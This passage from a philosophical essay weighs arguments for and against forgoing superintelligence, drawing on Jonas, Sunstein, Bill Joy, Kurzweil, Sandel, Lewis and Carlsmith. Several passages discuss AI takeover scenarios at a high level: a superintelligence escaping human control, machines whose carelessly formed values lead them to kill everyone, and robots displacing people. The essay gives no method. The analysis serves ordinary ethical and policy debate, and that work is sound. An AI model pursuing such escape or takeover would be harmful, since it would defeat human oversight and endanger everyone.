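The tie in the example illustrates a general objection by Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market for further tests protects some patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease it would have cured. If possible serious harm is enough to rule out a decision, the regulator can neither approve nor withhold the drug. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and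 overlook others. He accepted weak precaution and a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point about climate policy. In his example, which Rendall repeats, cutting emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring to power militarists who could start a nuclear war. A ban on superintelligence could lead to war more directly, if one government attacked another's computing centres to enforce it.

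Rendall replies that the evidence for different disasters is rarely equal. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, whereas Manson's chain of events is merely conceivable. But comparing probabilities helps only if extinction is enormously bad, not infinitely bad. If it were infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would be as bad as a 10% chance, since any fraction of infinity is still infinite. If the loss is finite, a 2% chance is clearly better than a 10% chance, and people could settle the tie by choosing the option with the lower chance of extinction.

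This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it doesn't always favour forgoing superintelligence. If the 2% chance of extinction recurred every century, it would add up to more than 11% over six centuries. Building would then be safer in the long run, provided that the 10% danger came only once and a successful superintelligence ended all the others. Rendall notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction as high as 10% a century. At that rate, a single century without superintelligence would be as dangerous as building it. But it is a hopeful forecast that superintelligence would end all other dangers, and Jonas would tell people not to rely on it when the forecast of disaster was equally well founded. Better laboratories and arms agreements might reduce those dangers without superintelligence.

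Rendall also defends Jonas's rule as the policy that would produce the best results overall, because people who calculated afresh each time might take such gambles too lightly. His defence is persuasive for fossil fuels, where the gain is cheaper energy, but weaker for superintelligence, because Bostrom thinks the possible gain is also astronomical. In the example, following the rule lowers humanity's expected value by 850 points, even if forgoing superintelligence carries no danger.

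Another reply to Sunstein appeals to irreversibility. Nobody can undo extinction, whereas a generation that declines to build superintelligence leaves the next one free to reconsider. This breaks the tie in favour of not building yet. Waiting also does irreversible harm, since people die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, and a plague might kill everyone in the meantime. For humanity as a whole, though, delay normally preserves more choices than risking extinction does. Bostrom accepted a similar asymmetry when he judged a small gain in safety to be worth millions of years of delay. But the argument depends on being able to reconsider later, so it counts against a ban meant to be permanent.

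Opponents can also distinguish between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one. A company whose machine kills everyone has killed them, whereas nobody has killed the victims of a natural plague, even if a superintelligence could have found a vaccine. Many people would refuse to let a doctor put an experimental vaccine in a city's water if it had a 10% chance of killing every resident, even to prevent an epidemic with a 2% chance of doing the same. The residents have not agreed to the risk, and nearly everyone alive would be in the same position if a company built superintelligence.

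This reply is strongest for an engineer who declines to build the machine. A government that imprisons anyone who tries to build it is actively preventing help, like someone who holds back a lifeguard. Still, it would be right to hold back a lifeguard whose method of rescue might drown all the other swimmers.

Jonas could not rely heavily on this distinction. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, he argued that anyone who controls other people's welfare is obliged to look after it. A parent who lets a baby starve fails in that obligation as surely as one who poisons the baby. If humanity had the power to prevent its own extinction, Jonas's ethics would require it to consider doing so. The distinction also brings the argument closer to a claim about duty, because it treats how a disaster comes about as relevant, along with how probable it is.

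### Safety and the length of a ban

In the guaranteed case, precaution gives no reason to forgo superintelligence. Maximin would favour building it unless the value claim is true, because the worst outcome of building it would be better than the best outcome of forgoing it. If forgoing it also left humanity exposed to plagues that the machine was certain to prevent, a strong precautionary principle might require people to build it. Jonas's objection to letting even a safe machine govern people would remain, but it doesn't rest on uncertainty.

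Outside the guaranteed case, precaution on its own supports only a pause, during which people may also learn more about what is right. If the uncertainty never ends, as Jonas believed, the pause could become permanent. The uncertainty is especially hard to resolve for superintelligence, because a realistic test of whether people could control it might itself be the gamble he prohibited.

Despite that difficulty, the danger might still become small enough. Engineers might learn a great deal from weaker systems, or find ways to check a machine's goals before they switch it on. People would still have to decide how small is small enough. Rendall thinks it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the Earth's atmosphere, even if that chance was only about three in a million. On a strict reading, Jonas's rule would forbid the bomb test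 even at those odds, if there were good grounds for believing in them. A less absolute rule would set a limit that later engineers might meet.

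## Bill Joy and the case for relinquishing dangerous technologies

Jonas addressed his imperative mainly to governments, but a few people might one day be able to cause a catastrophe without government help. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could not easily dismiss him as hostile to computers.

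Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Their products might be able to copy themselves, so one engineered virus or tiny machine could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge. The power to kill millions would then pass from states to small groups and even individuals, and a laboratory accident could be as deadly as an attack.

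Joy thought that people could reach this point without choosing it, through small advances that each seemed sensible. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody profits from publicising dangers. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%, and noted that Kurzweil, an optimist, gave humanity only a "better than even" chance of surviving.

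Joy's point about replication applies readily to superintelligence, because people can copy software in seconds. His point about materials applies less well, because companies train the most capable AI models in huge data centres, with specialised chips that few manufacturers can make. For now, that makes superintelligence more like a nuclear weapon than an engineered virus, and easier to prevent than Joy feared. This advantage could disappear if chips become cheaper or training more efficient. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who stole one would not need the data centre that produced it.

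### Displacement and dependence

Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that this would make people nearly immortal. Joy doubted that people who transferred their minds to machines would still be themselves, or even human.

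Joy took an argument about competition from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north wiped out most of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do something similar to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against each other for land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live, even if the robots had no hostility toward them. Moravec added that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

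Kurzweil's book also quoted a long passage on dependence on machines, and revealed only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. Even a kind elite would give the others harmless hobbies and treat the discontented as patients, so that they might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

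Unlike Moravec's prediction, this last scenario involves no disaster. Everyone is healthy and fed, so the objection to it still applies in the guaranteed case. The objection could support a duty claim, if people ought to govern themselves, or a value claim, if a contented life without freedom is worth no more than the lives people have now. Joy included the scenario among the dangers but never explained what makes such a life bad.

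### What Joy asked people to give up

Joy first considered two alternatives to relinquishment. People could settle other planets, but most would have to stay behind, and the settlers would probably take their problems with them. People could also build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy objected that such a system might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect.

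He therefore recommended giving up the technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he never listed those technologies. He didn't want to end all genetic engineering, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing. Critics who thought he wanted to abandon entire fields were going beyond what he wrote, but he didn't specify which research on intelligent machines should stop or how capable a machine could safely become.

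To enforce relinquishment, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and online, with new protections for trade secrets. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

Joy saw the history of nuclear weapons as an example of what happens when nobody stops in time. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had feared that Hitler would get one first, yet they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this to momentum, since the first test was almost ready. A 1946 plan for international control failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy thought his own generation had less excuse because it faced no enemy like Hitler. Many who favour rapid AI development now disagree, and usually name China as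 the rival.

Joy took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. These weapons took enormous effort to invent, but others could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody invented them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

The example is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. Joy wanted checks like those for biological weapons, but the convention has never had an inspectorate. The American decision still made sense, because a country that doesn't develop a new germ cannot leak it or teach others how to make it. A country that gave up superintelligence would benefit similarly if its rivals depended on copying its research, but if they could build superintelligence on their own, its restraint would not protect anyone from an uncontrollable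 machine.

### Happiness and fraternity

Near the end of the essay, Joy asked what people want technology for. He borrowed a list of four utopias from the French writer Jacques Attali: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Fraternity ties each person's happiness to that of others. Joy also cited the Dalai Lama's view that people should above all live with love and compassion, and that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. He concluded that near-immortality through robotics "may not be the most desirable utopia".

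These remarks don't depend on danger, so they could be the start of a claim about value, but they don't establish one. Wealth and knowledge can contribute to happiness without being the key to it. Joy himself wrote that industry had immeasurably improved everyone's life and that better treatments had helped his diabetic grandfather. Fraternity is also compatible with long life, since people who love each other usually want more time together. A theory of value would have to explain why cures and discoveries add nothing, or too little to matter, once people have friendship and compassion, and Joy didn't explain this. Each time he questioned the pursuit of more knowledge or longer life, he also mentioned the risk of destruction and asked whether the gains were worth that risk.

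Joy came closer to a theory of value when he quoted an ancient Greek idea of happiness as the use of one's powers "along lines of excellence" in a life that gives them scope. Machines that did everything better than people might reduce that scope even if they harmed nobody. Joy said that people will need meaningful challenges, but not whether sport, art or raising children could provide enough of them.

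Joy's appeal to humility is mostly about competence. He imagined that his grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, would have thought it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making simple things work. This argument would be much weaker if engineers became much better at their jobs. Joy also said she respected the order of life, which is closer to a religious objection, but he used that respect mainly to explain why common-sense views about danger are often right before there is scientific evidence for them.

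### Kurzweil and narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nobody could ban nanotechnology as a whole, because it came from countless separate projects to make things smaller. A broad ban, he said, would deny treatment to people with cancer and drive the research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts.

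Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard would require each machine to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that its operators could stop it from multiplying.

A ban on superintelligence that left most other AI alone might count as fine-grained too, but the line would be hard to draw. Engineers can leave a self-copying mechanism out of a machine, but no single component turns an AI system into a superintelligence. Work that makes a model better at designing drugs may also make it better at designing its successor. Legislators could limit computing power, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as programmers learned to build equally capable systems with less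 of it.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil made a claim that was not in his reply of 2000: only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies, and even that would probably fail. This objection to a broad ban is serious if dangerous research needs only a laptop, because the authorities would have to watch everyone who owned one. It is weaker while building superintelligence requires large data centres, which inspectors could monitor without reading private correspondence. Kurzweil's own programme also involves surveillance, since *Promise and Peril* includes computer-assisted monitoring by the police among the necessary protections.

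### More's moral objection

The transhumanist philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to it, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would leave the most powerful technologies to people full of hatred and ambition. He compared this to unilateral disarmament.

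The comparison assumes that whoever builds the technology controls it, which is generally true of missiles. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful country that builds one first to protect itself from reckless rivals may cause the disaster it fears. More's argument is stronger if the careful country has learned how to control a superintelligence and its rivals have not.

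More's moral argument was that delay kills people. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and could not see how anyone could justify holding back technologies that might end it. This is a strong objection to Joy's policy if it would stop medical research. It is weaker against a ban confined to superintelligence, because researchers could continue looking for cures with other tools. More also equated individual deaths with extinction, but when a person dies of old age, his children and his city continue, whereas extinction would end them too.

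More added that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits more than mere survival. An explorer may reasonably risk her own life for such ideals, but More did not explain what would entitle her to risk the lives of billions of people who don't share them.

### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

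In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid (2000) thought that Joy had left society out of his account. They recalled predictions from the 1950s that every home would have its own nuclear reactor. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drastically slowed the growth of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers boycotted them.

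A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), compares Joy to the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus expected the population to outgrow its food supply and calculated that the population could be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. The paper also argues that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did by building sewers and washing their hands. Exaggerated fears also do harm. Malthus's forecast helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and fear of new technologies could be used to justify repression.

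Some of their reassurance was about what machines could do. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense and command of language. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference had rated the possibility of robots displacing humanity at zero on a scale of zero to five. Progress in AI has since made the first judgement out of date, and the experts' rating is now weak evidence.

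Brown and Duguid's point about society doesn't depend on those forecasts, but it supports Joy more than they acknowledged. Boycotts and treaties restrained earlier technologies because people demanded restraint, as Joy did. Brown and Duguid conceded something like this when they wrote that Malthus, by sounding the alarm, helped to prevent the future he predicted. The harder problem is that society usually adapts after a failure it can survive, as the nuclear industry did after Chernobyl, and it might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped human control.

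### Joy's later statements

After leaving Sun, Joy told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything in the essay. He had written two book manuscripts on the subject but published neither, because he was not satisfied with the solutions in the second. He rejected central government control and wanted scientists to police themselves, though he thought only a catastrophe would persuade them to do so.

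In that interview Joy also responded to the charge of tyranny. He feared that a terrible attack would lead governments to create a police state, and suggested that people might have to give up some powerful technology to keep their civil liberties. Kurzweil, by contrast, thought that relinquishment would destroy freedom. Who is right depends on whether it takes more surveillance to stop people from building a dangerous technology or to stop them from misusing it once it exists. For superintelligence, it would be easier to watch a few large data centres than millions of users.

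The two men did agree about one case. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned American health authorities' decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They argued that scientists could share particular findings without releasing the full genetic sequence, and called for a huge programme to develop defences against viruses. Withholding only the sequence was a form of fine-grained relinquishment, but the proposal came too late because the sequence was already online.

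By 2006 Joy was a venture capitalist, and in his talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (Joy, 2006) he described his firm's new $200 million fund for pandemic defence. He also told his audience that more technology could not solve the problem he had raised in Wired, and he still wanted to limit individuals' access to what he called "pandemic power". Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, is therefore only partly right to take the talk as a sign that Joy had become cautiously optimistic.

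Joy also suggested making companies insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause. A note to his 2000 essay quotes a related argument that if nanotechnology developers had to bear the full cost of destroying the biosphere, they should never begin. An insurance premium that reflected the full risk of superintelligence might therefore amount to a ban.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

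Recent proposals focus on restricting what companies may build rather than what scientists may know. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. One condition is strong public support. The public could refuse a machine that every expert considered safe, so this condition would still matter if safety were guaranteed.

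In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closer than the statement does to forgoing superintelligence. He wants humanity to "close the gates" to systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy, and to enforce this with legal caps on computing power. Companies would instead build AI tools that remain under human control. But Aguirre argues mainly from the danger of losing control and from the benefits that tools could provide without that danger. Neither reason rules out building the more autonomous systems if it becomes possible to control them.

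Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for much less than Joy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. He calls for a slower pace, but the companies would continue towards more capable systems, so they would relinquish nothing in Joy's sense.

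### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently come closer to what Joy wanted. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that it could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops.

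The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. The group did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

This shows that researchers can give up a line of work before an accident forces them to, which Joy doubted in 2003. But they had an easier decision than AI companies do. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, so researchers lose little by giving up the bacteria, and a molecule is easy to distinguish from a living cell. No company depended on mirror bacteria for its survival. Even so, the scientists remained open to reconsidering if new evidence showed that the bacteria weren't dangerous.

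## Michael Sandel on life as a gift and the drive to mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to genetic enhancement, which means altering genes to make healthy people stronger, taller or cleverer. Joy and the biologists who gave up mirror-image bacteria worried about technologies that might kill people, but Sandel asks what would be wrong with enhancement even if it worked, was safe and was available to everyone. His objection therefore assumes something like the guaranteed case.

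The objection began as a 2002 paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body on which Sandel sat. The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement* recounts how he expanded the paper into a magazine essay and then, in 2007, into a short book.

### The argument from giftedness

*The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) begins by rejecting the usual objections to enhancement. Sandel argues that parents who choose a daughter's genes don't take away her freedom, because no child chooses her own genes anyway. He says the advantage of enhanced athletes would be no more unfair than the natural genetic advantages some athletes have always had. If growth hormone for some children made the rest relatively shorter, a government could tax the buyers and compensate everyone else. Sandel thinks enhancement would still be troubling, for reasons we can't express in terms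 of rights and fairness.

Sandel's own argument starts from giftedness, the idea that people's talents and lives are not wholly their own doing or at their disposal. His book adds that talents are not "even fully ours", as quoted in a review in the magazine America. This idea combines a fact about where talents come from with a moral claim about how people may use them. A good swimmer did nothing to earn her lungs, but it doesn't follow that there are limits on what she may do with them. A man who inherits a field did nothing to earn it either, and he may still build on it.

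Sandel's next premise is that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery, a wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit human desires. He considers this drive a fault because people who have it stop seeing what they were given as a gift. He thinks it would matter even if no child suffered from it.

Sandel tests the idea on two baseball players: Pete Rose, who had modest natural gifts and succeeded by grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who played with effortless grace. If both had taken drugs, many people would say this mainly betrayed the ideal of effort. Sandel disagrees, because he thinks the point of sport is excellence, which is partly a display of natural gifts. Nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. He sees enhancement as an extreme form of striving rather than a way to avoid it.

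Sandel's main example is parenthood. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they don't choose their children, so parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May called an "openness to the unbidden". A mother who has her son designed to be tall and musical loses some of that openness, even if she never bullies him and he grows up happy. Sandel supports curing sick children, which he thinks allows their natural capacities to flourish, and he thinks parents should help children develop their talents. He admits that genetic enhancement resembles the private tutors and tennis camps that ambitious parents already pay for, and concludes that this kind of parenting is a problem too.

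Sandel expects that humility, responsibility and solidarity would suffer if the drive to mastery prevailed. Raising children would no longer teach parents humility. Responsibility would grow until it became oppressive. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Solidarity would weaken because successful people have reason to share their wealth if their talents are partly luck, and less reason if they, or their parents, chose those talents.

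### Whether the builders' motives matter

The simplest way to apply Sandel's argument to superintelligence is to accuse its builders of the same drive to mastery. Some of them do talk about remaking the world. But in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), the philosopher Frances Kamm questions both whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and whether such a desire could make it impermissible. People who want a better memory usually want to remember things, and control is only their means. Even where the motive is bad, the act may be right. A surgeon who operates out of vanity should still operate. Likewise, an engineer who wants to be remembered for creating a god might build a machine that ends malaria, and people with malaria would have no reason to wish he hadn't built it.

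In the 2007 book, Sandel replied that he was concerned with a habit of mind and a way of life, not with accusing individuals of a sin that no good result could outweigh. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, examines what is worth keeping of Sandel's position after this reply. The reply makes the position milder, and Harry (2007), in a sympathetic review also titled *The Case Against Perfection*, takes Sandel to be explaining people's unease about enhancement rather than openly calling for a ban.

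The reply also leaves a gap because, as Douglas points out, Sandel rests nearly his whole case on the attitude that enhancement expresses and never weighs it against the benefits. If the attitude settles the matter on its own, Kamm's objection stands. If it is one drawback among others, someone has to weigh it against the benefits, which would be large for a machine that cured most cancers. An objection to the builders' character also can't support forgoing superintelligence, because it would no longer apply if humbler people built the same machine.

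### A world at people's disposal

A second version of the argument concerns the effect of superintelligence on everyone else's outlook. Sandel ends his essay by warning that mastery may leave people with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". A machine that could redesign a coral reef or a person's temperament on request would bring people closer to that condition than gene therapy could. Making the machine safer would not help, because the more reliably it did what people wanted, the less would remain that nobody had chosen.

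In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane says he thinks Sandel has confused mastery with wilfulness. A wilful person accepts no standard except her own wishes, while someone who masters the violin or stops an epidemic has to submit to facts and standards she didn't invent. Nobody will ever be able to choose the past or the rules of arithmetic. Kahane adds that parents who only wanted to assert their will would pick a child's traits at random, as natural reproduction already does.

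He also asks who gives the gift Sandel describes. An event is unbidden relative to one person if she didn't choose it, and absolutely unbidden if nobody did. If God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, and a believer who accepts misfortune is trusting a plan. If God doesn't exist, there is no giver, and it is hard to see why people should accept a bad outcome that they could improve. Religious believers can name a giver, but Sandel wanted his argument to persuade people who have no religion.

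Part of the argument survives this objection, because humility doesn't need a giver, even if gratitude may. A woman who knows that her talent for mathematics was luck has a reason not to be smug and a reason to share what it earns her. But luck gives her no reason to leave natural endowments alone. Kamm makes a similar point about medicine, which also masters what nature has given, since cancer cells and tornadoes are as natural as a good singing voice. Sandel can reply that healing restores natural capacities and enhancement exceeds them. But then he is using an idea of health to decide which gifts people should keep, and that idea would permit a superintelligence to cure every disease.

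Not all the losses that Sandel predicted would follow, either. He describes how accurate genetic tests could ruin voluntary insurance, because people who expected long and healthy lives would leave and premiums would soar for everyone else. A superintelligence might predict illness even better, but a law requiring everyone to join would keep the insurance going. Solidarity more broadly might even become easier to defend. If machines did most skilled work, talent would earn little, and the machines' owners could hardly claim that their wealth reflected their gifts. Danaher, who writes on law and enhancement, accepts that solidarity is valuable but warns against overestimating its value.

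Responsibility would grow, as Sandel feared. If a machine could prevent any drought, each drought would happen because somebody had decided to allow it, and farmers whose wells ran dry could demand to know who. They would probably still prefer this to droughts that nobody could stop, because they could challenge the decision.

Sandel's worry is most convincing when it is about humility. Kahane himself describes a spoiled child who immediately gets whatever he wants and has lost sight of the fact that the world still resists his will. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, likewise interprets Sandel as fearing that people will believe they are masters, whether or not they are. A society served by a superintelligence for generations could easily come to believe this. That would be a real loss, even in the guaranteed case, but it has to be weighed against longer lives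 and fewer diseases, so it doesn't show that a future without superintelligence would be just as good.

Kahane also turns the charge of mastery against Sandel's side. He argues that anyone who prohibits a technology to keep life unpredictable is trying to control the future, perhaps out of fear of a less familiar kind of unpredictability. This is a fair description of a worldwide ban, which controls other people, but it fits restraint in general less well. A man who locks his drinks cabinet is controlling himself, and Jonas thought the ability to stop was exactly the kind of power modern societies lacked.

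### What is given in a machine

A third version of the argument objects to making a mind to order. Sandel was writing about human children, whose parents can leave the genetic lottery alone instead of designing them. Machines have no such lottery, so engineers have to choose the data, the training method and the behaviour to reward, whether or not they choose carefully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of ten essays about how agents with different values should share power. In the essay on C. S. Lewis, he writes that an AI's values have no default natural enough to treat as sacred. On the pessimistic view he examines, the values that AIs would acquire if nobody took care would lead them to kill everyone.

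Even an AI system is partly given, in Sandel's sense. Its developers didn't invent the human language it learns from, and training produces abilities and habits that nobody asked for. In this respect they are more like parents than watchmakers. But developers would be reckless to follow Sandel's advice and accept whatever arrives. Parents can safely be open to the unbidden partly because a newborn can't harm large numbers of people.

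This suggests an argument from duty against building superintelligence, though Sandel didn't make it. If it is wrong to design a mind to order, and also wrong to release an undesigned mind that could overpower everyone, then it is wrong to make a mind that powerful at all.

The argument's weak point is the premise that designing a mind is wrong. If the machine feels nothing, designing it seems no worse than designing a bridge. If it does have feelings and interests, Kamm's discussion of parents is relevant. She argues that before a child exists there is nobody to accept or reject, so parents may hope for good qualities in general and owe acceptance only to the particular child they go on to have. Similarly, developers could design a mind carefully before it exists but would wrong it if they kept rewriting it afterwards because it displeased them. But training consists of thousands of small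 revisions to a system that already partly works, and nobody can say at which revision there is first somebody to accept or reject.

Kamm had a different worry about enhancement. People have little imagination, so parents who designed children would aim at the few good qualities they could think of and miss others that chance might have produced. A narrow idea of the good would do far more damage in a machine that shaped a whole civilisation. That risk is a reason to involve many people in the design and go slowly, but not to forgo superintelligence.

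A critic might also object that building superintelligence is the opposite of mastery. In the opening essay of his series, Carlsmith compares advanced AI to a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans. People who created such a species would give up their rule over the planet and face more surprises than any parent does. On this view, building superintelligence might correct the drive to mastery that Sandel criticizes.

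The objection is clever but mostly fails. People who lose control of a superintelligence they built were no less ambitious in building it. Releasing something dangerous is also different from accepting what comes, because it puts other people at risk too. But the objection does reveal a limit. The charge of mastery applies best to a machine that obeys, and the charge of recklessness to one that might do harm. Neither clearly applies to a superintelligence that people don't control and have no need to fear.

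### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, identifies people whom mastery would wrong, which Sandel's argument does not do. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The owners of aeroplanes and radio stations can deny others the use of them, and can also bomb people or flood them with propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over whether later generations exist.

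Lewis then considered the power each generation has over the next, which has been weak so far because children are stubborn and educational theories mostly fail. He argued that if one generation learned to give its descendants whatever desires it liked, it would rule everyone who came later. Within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would rule billions. "Each new power won by man is a power over man as well," he wrote. The last generations would have wonderful machines but less power than anyone before them, because their ancestors would have decided how they used the machines.

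Lewis thought that the Conditioners would also have nothing to guide them. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. Lewis called this morality the Tao and believed that all the great cultures shared it. The Conditioners would regard conscience as a product, so they couldn't rely on their own consciences to decide what kind to produce in others. Only their impulses would be left, and it would be a matter of luck whether any of those were kind.

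Carlsmith sees an uncomfortable likeness between the Conditioners and people who try to give AI systems the right values. If these systems came to steer the future, whoever chose their values would influence everyone born afterwards. A worldwide vote would hardly change this, because the voters would be a tiny fraction of the people affected. The likeness would remain even if good results were guaranteed, because it would still be unsettled who was entitled to choose them.

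Carlsmith nevertheless rejects most of Lewis's argument. Suppose that someone can create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and chooses Bob. Alice never existed, so nobody has altered her brain against her will. Bob isn't a slave either, because he deliberates and acts on his own desires as freely as a man whose desires came from chance. Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis's standard condemns too much. If there is no objective morality, and shaping someone's values without one is tyranny, then a father who teaches his small daughter to share is a tyrant. Lewis never says what people should do if there is no objective morality, and the unpleasantness of that possibility is no evidence against it.

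These replies answer the charge of slavery better than the charge of inequality. Bob may be free in every way that Carlsmith describes and still live under institutions that he can't change because machines built before his birth protect them. Lewis was right that this would be an extraordinary power for one generation to take. But the natural remedy is to leave later generations able to revise what they inherit, and a superintelligence might be built to allow that. A permanent ban would also be one generation's decision about all the others, though it would be easier to reverse. *The Invention of Man* (2008), a response to Lewis, grants that he raised profound questions, including whether people who modify their own minds would become freer or more enslaved.

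### Carlsmith on respect for what people did not make

Carlsmith's own concern about control begins with an attitude he calls deep atheism, a mistrust of both nature and intelligence as such. His main example is Yudkowsky. Someone who expects neither nature nor a clever machine to produce good results will conclude that the right people must steer everything, and Carlsmith worries that this can lead such a person to seek extreme control over the universe.

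In "On green", Carlsmith looks for what such people might be missing. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose five colours he uses as labels for human motives. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green covers nature, tradition and humility. He notes that green can be restated in terms of each of the other colours, as a warning that people know too little to interfere, that they may violate someone's rights, or that they are too weak to succeed. A superintelligence would make its owners far less ignorant and weak, and much of this advice would then no longer apply to them. He thinks that green has more to offer than these warnings, and that people with enormous power might need it most.

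It offers, among other things, a kind of respect. Carlsmith imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber. This seems wrong to him, but not because the forest might contain a vaccine or because hikers enjoy the tree. He also doesn't think the redwood is conscious or has rights. He admits that he can't explain the respect he feels, that it might not survive reflection, and that the tree's size may be influencing him.

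Carlsmith would extend respect to superintelligences as well. If an emissary arrived from a civilisation billions of years old, he thinks people should fear what it could do and consider its moral claims, but also listen to it and be interested in how it judges them, as a sensible child with some backbone would treat adults who might be dangerous. Such respect is a reason not to think of a superintelligence merely as a tool with adjustable settings, though it isn't a reason to avoid building one. Carlsmith doesn't want respect to replace caution. In the first essay of the series, he gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among bears until one of them ate him.

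Green also includes pleasure in what people don't control. Conversation, surfing and dancing all need a partner or a wave with its own momentum, and love would be different if people could design their lovers. Carlsmith therefore expects that even a very good future could lose something by making everything a matter of choice. He wonders whether a wise civilisation would give up certain powers even if it understood them, as Prospero does at the end of *The Tempest*. This is the nearest he comes to supporting relinquishment. He also says that such a future would probably be far better than the present overall, and that the wrong kind of green could lead people "catastrophically astray". He shares much of Sandel's unease but rejects Sandel's value claim.

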